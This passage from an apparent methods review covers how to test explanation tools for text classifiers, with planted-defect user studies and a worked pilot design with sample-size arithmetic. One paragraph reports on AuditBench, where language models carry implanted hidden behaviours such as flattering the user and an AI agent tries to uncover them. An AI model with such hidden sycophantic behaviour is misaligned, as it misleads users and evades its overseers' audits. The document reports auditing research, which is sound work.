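Guo and colleagues define an explanation's value for debugging as the repaired model's performance on test data, and its value for auditing as whether the person names the right fault. A study should measure both, because someone can identify a fault correctly but still choose a bad repair.

To count false alarms, researchers have to test each suspicion, because a word may be linked to a label in the training data without the classifier relying on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes an automatic test. A language model proposes patterns, statistical tests discard those with no reliable link to a label, and another language model rewrites texts to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the linked label falls, the classifier was using the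 pattern. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on nine of ten suspected patterns, while RoBERTa, a similar network, relied on six. On sentiment, the test found no pattern that the classifiers relied on.

Despite that last result, sentiment classifiers can rely on shortcuts. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) studied film reviews that include a score such as "6/10". Reversing the score, for example from 1 to 9, changed a BERT classifier's label for 34% of these reviews. An automatic search can miss a shortcut, so researchers should also test users' suspicions that don't match a planted defect before counting them as false alarms.

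A correct suggestion can lower held-out accuracy if the held-out texts share the training data's defect. In an invented example, a shop gives away products in return for reviews. A fifth of its reviews mention a "free sample", and 95% of those are positive. The classifier labels every review with that phrase as positive and gets 88% of the other reviews right, so its overall accuracy is 89.4%. A user suggests ignoring the phrase, and the repaired classifier gets 88% of all reviews right. A shifted test set comes from a second shop, where a fifth of reviews also mention a free sample but only half of those are positive, so the original classifier mislabels the other half.

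| Test set of 1,000 reviews | Correct before | Correct after | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out (same shop) | 190 + 704 = 894 | 880 | −1.4 |
| Shifted (second shop) | 100 + 704 = 804 | 880 | +7.6 |

Measuring only held-out accuracy would have made this hint look harmful. Similarly, the religion networks in *FIND* lost 2.5 points on newsgroup posts but gained 6.8 on web pages. Deleting a useful word such as "problems", however, would probably lower accuracy on both kinds of text.

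### Nine students looking for planted words

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested people on planted defects. They altered film reviews so that certain adjectives, first names or pronouns revealed the label in the training data but not in the test data. The participants were nine graduate students in language processing or machine learning who had worked with similar models, so they were close to advanced users.

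Each student did three tasks, each with a different display and type of defect. Each task had ten misclassified reviews, and students could type in their own texts to test their ideas.

| Display | Planted words identified | Texts tried | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Heat map of the misclassified review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training reviews with their important words highlighted | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

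Most students gave up early when they were given whole training reviews with nothing to show which words mattered. Highlighting those words made a large difference. The gap between the last two displays is less certain because only nine people used each. The students also came from the researchers' own universities, and the paper doesn't report how many harmless words they wrongly named.

### Are planted defects too easy?

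A planted defect is usually a single word with an unusually strong link to one label, and participants know there is something to find. Real faults can be weaker, involve whole phrases, and overlap. Success on planted defects may therefore be a poor predictor of success in ordinary debugging.

Recent work on language models gives this objection some support. *AuditBench* (2026) introduces 56 language models that have hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, and an AI agent that tries to uncover them. The agent's success depended strongly on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from artificial documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from examples of the behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses similar tests and acknowledges that a tool's benefit on implanted behaviours may not carry over to those that arise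 naturally.

But planted defects are not always easy to find. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study missed more than half of the planted problems on average, and so did the nine students, even with the best display. These failures are informative because a tool that doesn't help people find an obvious fault is unlikely to help with a subtle one. Success is weaker evidence, but researchers could strengthen it by varying the difficulty, for example by removing 60%, 80% or all of the negative sentences that contain "movie", and by including a real fault that developers have already confirmed.

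### Compared with a list of mistakes

Developers without a heat map can still read the texts that the classifier got wrong. A fair control group of advanced users would therefore have a searchable list of mistakes, the same time and the same freedom to try new sentences. The study of nine students had no such group, so it can't show how many of the planted words the students would have found by reading the misclassified reviews alone.

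This control could be hard to beat. Suppose the classifier with the "movie" defect labels 1,000 ordinary sentences, about 33 of which contain "movie". It mislabels 17 of those and 10% of the rest, or 97. "Movie" then appears in 15% of the mistakes but only 3.3% of the sentences, so a developer who counted words would soon notice it.

An image experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* gives a rough idea of how much people can learn from predictions alone. The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed ten predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Twelve suggested snow as a possible reason for the predictions before seeing any explanation, and 25 did so after seeing which parts of the pictures had influenced them. The explanations probably helped, but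 the students were also seeing the same pictures for the second time.

In *FeatureInsight*, Brooks, Lee and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which people suggested new groups of words for a text classifier to use. Their ideas were significantly better when they saw visual summaries of misclassified texts rather than the raw texts, especially when they could examine sets of mistakes together. This supports summarising mistakes visually, which doesn't require explaining the classifier's reasoning. Participants in a test of *ModelTracker*, another error-analysis tool, preferred it to traditional tools "without a loss in model performance", but this doesn't show that the tool improved performance.

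The AI agent in *AuditBench* did best with tools that only asked the model questions. Tools that examined the model's internals sometimes helped, but several that did well when tested separately did not make the agent more successful. This result may not hold for people, but it is another reason to compare a heat map with simpler tools.

A heat map's potential advantage over a list of errors is clearest when the test data have the same defect as the training data. If neither set has negative sentences containing "movie", the classifier can treat the word as evidence for positive without making any test errors as a result. A heat map of the correctly labelled sentences would still show this. To measure the advantage, a study should give participants some texts that the classifier got right for the wrong reason, as well as misclassified ones.

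## A worked pilot design for novices and advanced users

In a test of a heat map, novices may misunderstand the task, and advanced users may spot a planted defect in the first minute. A pilot study can reveal such problems before a team pays for a full study. The pilot described here, with 24 novices and eight advanced users, is an illustration that nobody has run. Its time limits, payments and thresholds are examples for a real team to adapt.

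### Two versions of one classifier

The researchers train a sentiment classifier on reviews of household appliances. For version A, they remove every negative review containing "battery" from the training data, so that the classifier learns to treat the word as praise. Idahl and colleagues used this method with "movie". The researchers make version B the same way with "delivery", which is about equally common. Before recruiting anyone, they confirm that each version has learned its defect and that the heat map shows it.

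The advanced users need both versions because each of them searches for a defect twice. The novices use only version A.

### The novices' session

Twelve novices see heat maps and twelve see only the classifier's predictions. The session takes about 45 minutes:

1. Participants give consent and answer background questions (3 minutes).
2. A tutorial explains what the classifier does and how to read a heat map (8 minutes).
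3. Participants answer six questions that check whether they can read the colours (4 minutes).
4. A program assigns each person to a group at random. Everyone then studies 16 reviews with the classifier's label and probability, and the heat-map group also sees the coloured words (12 minutes).
5. Everyone predicts the classifier's answers to 16 new reviews, without labels or colours (12 minutes).
6. Participants say what confused them, and the researchers explain the study (6 minutes).

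The reading check includes colours that conflict with common sense, such as a dark "the" beside a pale "terrible". Each of the six questions has four options, and participants must answer five correctly to pass. Someone guessing at random would pass about once in 200 attempts.

Everyone takes the heat-map check before random assignment, including those later assigned to the group without heat maps. If only the heat-map group took it, and the researchers excluded those who failed, that group would lose its least careful members while the other group kept them. Heat maps would then seem to help even if they had no effect.

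The test measures simulatability, and its 16 reviews fall into four equal groups:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 4, of which 2 mention "battery" | 4 |
| Negative reviews | 4 | 4, of which 2 mention "battery" |

A novice who only judges each review's sentiment scores eight out of 16. One who has also learned that the classifier counts "battery" as praise gets the two misclassified complaints about batteries right as well and scores ten, a gain of 12.5 percentage points.

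This helps the researchers choose a target for the main study. If novices learn nothing from heat maps except the defect, an average gain of 5 points means that 40 more novices in every 100 learned it (5 / 12.5). A team could reasonably decide that a smaller benefit would not justify the tool.

Answers about the same review are not independent, so the researchers prepare four sets of 16 test reviews, and three people in each group see each set. The main study should also have a third group that sees randomly coloured words. The pilot can omit this group because it would use screens and instructions that the pilot already tests.

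### The advanced users' session

Each advanced user searches one version of the classifier with the heat-map tool and the other with a searchable list of errors. With both tools, they can also read correctly classified reviews and try out sentences of their own. Two people follow each of these sequences:

| First search | Second search |
|---|---|
| Heat maps, version A | Error list, version B |
| Heat maps, version B | Error list, version A |
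| Error list, version A | Heat maps, version B |
| Error list, version B | Heat maps, version A |

Each tool comes first for four people and is paired with each version four times, so neither practice nor an easier defect favours one tool on average.

The session lasts 110 minutes: 5 minutes for consent, 30 for the tutorial and practice, 5 for the reading check, 25 for each of the two searches, 5 for a break and 15 for an interview. The practice period is long because the DeepNLPVis developers needed nearly as much time to get used to their tool. Before the first search, participants write down the faults they expect in such a classifier, so the researchers can later tell which hints were new.

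The researchers record whether each person names the planted word, how long it takes, and how many of their other suspicions are false. They also ask each person to propose a repair, which the researchers can carry out and test afterwards.

Someone who did not design the tool runs the interview. It starts with open questions, such as what the participant would have done next at work. The interviewer reveals the planted word only at the end, and asks anyone who missed it to look at the heat map again. Some will say they never saw the word, and others that they saw it and thought it made sense. The first group needs a clearer display, but even a perfectly clear one might not help the second.

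Because novices and advanced users do different tasks, the pilot can't show which group benefits more. That comparison would take far more people anyway.

### Recruitment, pay and records

In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited people without formal AI training through the website Prolific. Each participant used one of two browser tools that show how a language model produces text. PatchLens lets users inspect and change the model's internal state, while the older Transformer Explainer illustrates how such a model is built. The researchers approved submissions from 70 people and kept 61 in the analysis. Four of the nine people excluded had filled in the screening survey repeatedly, changing their stated background until they qualified.

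A screening survey can make it harder for people to misrepresent their experience by listing a dozen activities, such as editing videos and training a text classifier, without revealing which ones disqualify them. The researchers should also accept only the first response from each account. They can ask advanced users about recent debugging work. Recruiting from at least four employers reduces the risk that all eight advanced users share the same habits.

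PatchLens participants received $12 for a median of 54 minutes, or about $13 an hour. In the illustration, 24 novices receive $12 each for 45 minutes, and 8 advanced users receive $120 each. The total is $1,248 before fees, with about three-quarters going to advanced users. A novice who fails the reading check receives $4 for the first 15 minutes.

The consent form says that the researchers will record the session, that the classifier makes mistakes, and that people who stop early will still be paid. It does not mention the planted word. A pilot can also test the consent procedure, which EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Pilot Studies* lists among the uses of pilots, along with checking how much time and effort a study requires.

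The software logs each review a person opens, each search they run and each sentence they try, with the time. Logs need testing too. PatchLens users could copy part of the model's internal state from one prompt to another, but the exported log recorded only one prompt per run, so the researchers undercounted people's own prompts. One participant was also assigned to both tools. A researcher could catch faults like these by taking part in a pilot session and comparing the log with their own notes.

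### How much to teach first

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, put an unusual amount of work into their tutorial. Their tool explains a prediction by showing the weight of evidence for each fact:

weight of evidence = log(odds of the label given the fact / odds of the label before)

If a fever doubles the odds that a patient has flu, its weight of evidence is log 2. A fact that makes flu less likely has a negative weight.

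After several rounds of piloting, the researchers settled on a tutorial of about 40 minutes that included questions to check understanding. Ten machine learning practitioners then took the tutorial and used the tool to answer questions about a classifier of news articles. They spent an average of 1.7 hours on the study and received $40 each.

The tutorial still confused some participants. Seven of the ten struggled with prior probabilities (how likely each label is before anyone looks at the facts) and spent a third of their tutorial time on them. Some confused a negative weight with a negative value of the fact, and two answered questions wrongly as a result. Those who spent longer on the tutorial tended to do better afterwards, but this may be because careful people took more time over everything.

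A long tutorial makes it more likely that the test measures the tool rather than people's confusion about it. But it also tires participants, and the results may not apply to ordinary users, few of whom would study for 40 minutes before reading a heat map. The example design therefore gives novices an 8-minute tutorial and uses the reading check to find out whether that is enough. The researchers should first try the tutorial on three or four people, rewriting it between sessions, so that they can fix confusing sentences before the 24 novices see them.

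### What the pilot can settle

Leon, Davis and Kraemer (2011), in *The role and interpretation of pilot studies in clinical research*, list practical things a pilot can measure, including how many people enrol each month, how many stay in each group, and how long an assessment takes. They also explain that a pilot should have a control group, even though nobody will test the difference between the groups, because people may behave differently when they might not get the treatment. In the illustration, novices who see only predictions may get bored and leave, and a pilot with only a heat-map group would not show this.

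The 24 novices are enough to show whether the test is far too easy or far too hard. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the margin of error for the average of all 24 is about 6 points (2.07 × 15 / √24). Hase and Bansal's students averaged 63% on similarly balanced film reviews before they saw explanations. An average near 50% would suggest a floor effect, where people do no better than guessing, and an average near 100% would be a ceiling effect.

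Individual answers can show that a participant misunderstood the task. A novice who correctly predicts the classifier's output on all eight reviews it classified correctly, but on at most one that it misclassified, has almost certainly judged the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier. Someone who guessed would produce that pattern about once in 7,000 tests. If several novices show it, that is a reason to rewrite the instructions.

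The pilot also gives the coders practice. Two PatchLens researchers independently coded participants' comments and reached an agreement of only 0.47, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They then discussed every difference. Coders who find low agreement in a pilot can sharpen their definitions before the main study.

Estimates of dropout are rougher. If 28 people start and four leave, the rate is 14%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 32%. *Pilot Trial Characteristics, Postpilot Design Modifications, and Feasibility of Full-Scale Trials* compares 16 pilots with the full medical trials that followed. The pilots' estimates of dropout were right on average but varied considerably. If none of the 24 novices reports a problem such as eye strain, as many as one in eight similar people might still have it. This estimate uses the rule of three, which Leon and colleagues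 recommend for events that nobody in a group of n people experienced, and which puts the upper limit at about 3/n.

### Why it can't show whether heat maps work

The difference between the two groups of novices is much less certain than their overall average:

margin of error = 2.07 × 15 × √(2/12) = 12.7 points

If the heat-map group scored 5 points higher, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 18. The advanced users' results would be no more conclusive. A standard test would show a significant difference between the tools only if at least six of the eight users found the defect only with heat maps and none found it only with the error list.

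*Pilot Studies*, a guide from the US National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health (NCCIH), gives a second reason not to use pilots as early tests of a treatment. Researchers at that stage don't know whether they are delivering it properly. If the novices in the pilot misread the colours, their scores would reveal little about heat maps that people can read.

The effect observed in a small pilot is too imprecise to set the sample size for the main study. Leon and colleagues give an example with 18 people per group and an observed difference of half a standard deviation. The confidence interval runs from −0.17 to 1.17 standard deviations, and they calculate that the main study might need as few as 12 people per group or as many as 576. Even this range is too narrow, because the interval includes zero, and if there is no effect, no sample is large enough to detect one.

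Researchers also tend to skip the main study when a pilot finds a small effect, because the study looks too expensive. The pilots that do lead to main studies therefore tend to overestimate the effect, and the main studies end up too small. Albers and Lakens (2018), in *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased*, call this follow-up bias.

Suppose heat maps really add 5 points and the team can afford 60 novices per group, enough to reliably detect a gain of about 7.7 points. The team goes ahead only if the pilot shows a gain of at least 7.7 points.

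- About a third of pilots would pass this test by luck.
- The average gain in those pilots would be 11.7 points, more than twice the truth.
- A gain of 11.7 points would seem to require only 26 people per group.
- A study of that size would detect the real 5-point gain about 22% of the time.

### How large the main study should be

The target should come from a judgement about what would be worth having. Julius Sim of Keele University draws this distinction for medical trials, where a pilot can supply the standard deviation but clinicians should decide what difference matters. In the illustration, the researchers have already settled on 5 points. For an 80% chance of detecting that gain, the formula used earlier gives the number of people per group:

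n = 15.7 × (standard deviation / target)² = 15.7 × (15 / 5)² ≈ 142

If the main study loses participants at the same rate as the PatchLens study, which kept 61 of 70, it will need to start with 163 per group.

The pilot's standard deviation is also uncertain. With 12 people in each group, an estimate of 15 points is compatible with a true value between 11.6 and 21.2. The required sample size depends on the square of this value, so the main study might need between 85 and 283 people per group. At $12 per person, two groups would cost between $2,040 and $6,792. A cautious team could plan for 191 people per group, which would be enough unless the true standard deviation is in the top fifth of the values the pilot suggests.

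Changing the test may be cheaper than recruiting more people. Much of the variation in scores is luck, because the score of a person who can predict 65% of the classifier's answers will vary by about 12 percentage points from one set of 16 reviews to another (√(0.65 × 0.35 / 16)). A longer test reduces this variation. The pilot could instead add a test before the learning stage and adjust for each person's first score. Either change adds about 12 minutes.

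| Test | Novices per group | Minutes each | Total hours, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 reviews after learning | 142 | 45 | 213 |
| 16 before and 16 after | 123 | 57 | 234 |
| 32 reviews after learning | 97 | 57 | 184 |

Assuming the extra questions don't tire people, the longer final test needs the fewest people and the least time overall.

Lincroft and colleagues also tested people only after they had used the tools, partly to save time and partly to avoid drawing attention to the material in the test. The PatchLens group answered 7.44 of 13 questions correctly and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66, but without an earlier test we can't tell how much either group learned. We also can't tell whether the Transformer Explainer group knew more at the start, though it was more interested in AI by two-thirds of a standard deviation.

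The study could reliably detect only differences of at least 2.2 questions, so the gap of 1.22 was inconclusive. Part of the gap came from one question whose answers all mentioned the model's "weights", a term that Transformer Explainer used and the PatchLens lessons did not. Without that question, the gap was 0.91. The researchers noticed this only when they reviewed the questions after the study. Their earlier pilot with ten philosophy students had focused on usability and revealed unclear controls and a fault in how the tool handled stray spaces. A pilot should check the test questions as thoroughly as the tool.

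### How many problems eight users will reveal

The earlier calculation of how likely ten interviews are to reveal an objection also works for problems with a tool. If a share p of users would run into a particular problem, the chance that at least one of n users does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of users who would have the problem | Chance with 5 users | Chance with 8 users |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 34% |
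| 10% | 41% | 57% |
| 20% | 67% | 83% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.6% |

Eight users will probably reveal anything that troubles one user in five, but they will miss most problems that affect one in twenty.

The formula assumes that the researchers notice each problem when it occurs and that users are independent of one another. Suppose a problem affects 40% of developers at half of all companies, because of the software they are used to, and none at the other half. Overall, it affects 20% of developers. Eight developers from eight randomly chosen companies have an 83% chance of revealing it, but eight from one randomly chosen company have only a 49% chance, since that company may be unaffected.

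Putting an average for all problems into the formula is also misleading. If half of a tool's problems affect 38% of users and the other half affect 2%, the average is again 20%. But eight users would find about 98% of the common problems and 15% of the rare ones, or 56% in total, compared with the 83% the formula gives for the average.

### Rules for going on, revising or stopping

*CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) provides a checklist for reporting randomised pilots of medical trials. Its items include any criteria that the researchers set in advance for deciding whether to proceed, as *A randomised feasibility trial of an employer-based intervention* explains. *Design, analysis, and reporting of pilot studies in HIV* found such criteria in only 2% of 248 pilots.

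For the illustration, the rules could look like this:

| Measure | Go on | Revise and pilot again |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who pass the reading check | At least 80% | Fewer than 80% |
| Median length of the novices' session | Up to 50 minutes | Over 50 minutes |
| Novices who leave after assignment, before 24 have finished | Up to 4 | 5 or more |
| Average test score of all 24 novices | 55% to 85% | Below 55% or above 85% |
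| Novices who judge the reviews instead of predicting | Up to 2 | 3 or more |
| Searches in which an advanced user finds the planted word | 3 to 13 of 16 | Fewer than 3 or more than 13 |
| Hints that both coders classify in the same way | At least 80% | Fewer than 80% |

None of these rules depends on which group or tool did better, so the team can't abandon the project over a disappointing difference or keep a faulty design because of a promising one.

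The researchers should stop if a second pilot breaks the same rule, or if the main study would cost more than they have. For example, if they can pay for only 200 novices per group, they can't reliably detect a 5-point gain when the standard deviation is above 17.8. They could then lengthen the test, but they shouldn't raise the target to 8 points just because they can afford it, since they should choose the target on its merits. If they can't find eight advanced users within two months, they should continue with only the novices.

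Rules like these will sometimes give the wrong answer. If 20% of novices would leave the main study, there is still a 31% chance that four or fewer leave the pilot. If only 10% would leave the main study, there is a 14% chance that five or more leave the pilot. The researchers should therefore look at why people left as well as how many did.

### What to preregister, and why to keep the data apart

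The researchers should preregister the pilot by publishing a dated plan before they collect data. The plan should contain the rules above, the number of participants, the criteria for excluding participants, and a statement that the researchers will not test whether heat maps work.

The plan for the main study comes after the pilot. It should fix:

- the target of 5 points and the number of people
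- the main outcome, which is the score on all the test reviews, with separate scores for the classifier's right and wrong answers
- the rule for choosing reviews
- the comparisons between heat maps, random colours and predictions alone
- a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between reviews
- the definition of finding the planted defect, and the coding guide for hints

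The rule for choosing reviews matters because researchers can bias the main study without meaning to. If they drop the pilot reviews on which heat maps did badly, the main study will favour heat maps. Seetahul, Elsherif and colleagues (2026), in *What Pilot Studies Can (and Cannot) Do for Validity in Psychological Research*, warn against such selection, which readers can't detect if they see only the final materials.

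One safeguard is to hide the group labels while deciding what to change. The researchers can still drop a review that every participant got right. They can also estimate the standard deviation, since ignoring the labels would raise it only from 15 to 15.2 if the groups truly differed by 5 points.

The pilot's participants should not count towards the main study. Leon and colleagues point out that the methods will probably change after the pilot, even if only slightly, so the two studies would not measure quite the same thing. They allow a rare exception for studies that plan in advance to combine the data and control the extra risk of a false positive.

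That risk can be substantial. Suppose that heat maps have no effect, but the researchers go ahead only if the pilot shows a gain of at least 7.7 points. They then add the pilot's 12 people per group to 60 new ones. Among the studies that go ahead, the chance of a significant result in favour of heat maps rises from 2.5% to about 9%, because each includes data from a pilot that favoured heat maps by chance.

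Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that dropping unpromising pilots can be an inefficient way to produce false positives, because each abandoned pilot uses up participants. Seetahul and colleagues describe a more effective way to produce them, in which researchers try several analyses on the pilot data, keep the one that looks best and then add more participants. Keeping the pilot data separate from the main study's data protects against both practices.

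The researchers should still publish the pilot, including the data for each group and the tutorial versions that failed, so that another team teaching novices to read heat maps could start from the tutorial that worked. *A call for greater transparency in piloting* (Handley-Miner, Bochynska and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 135 psychology researchers. Most said they pilot at least 80% of their studies, yet published papers rarely describe these pilots.
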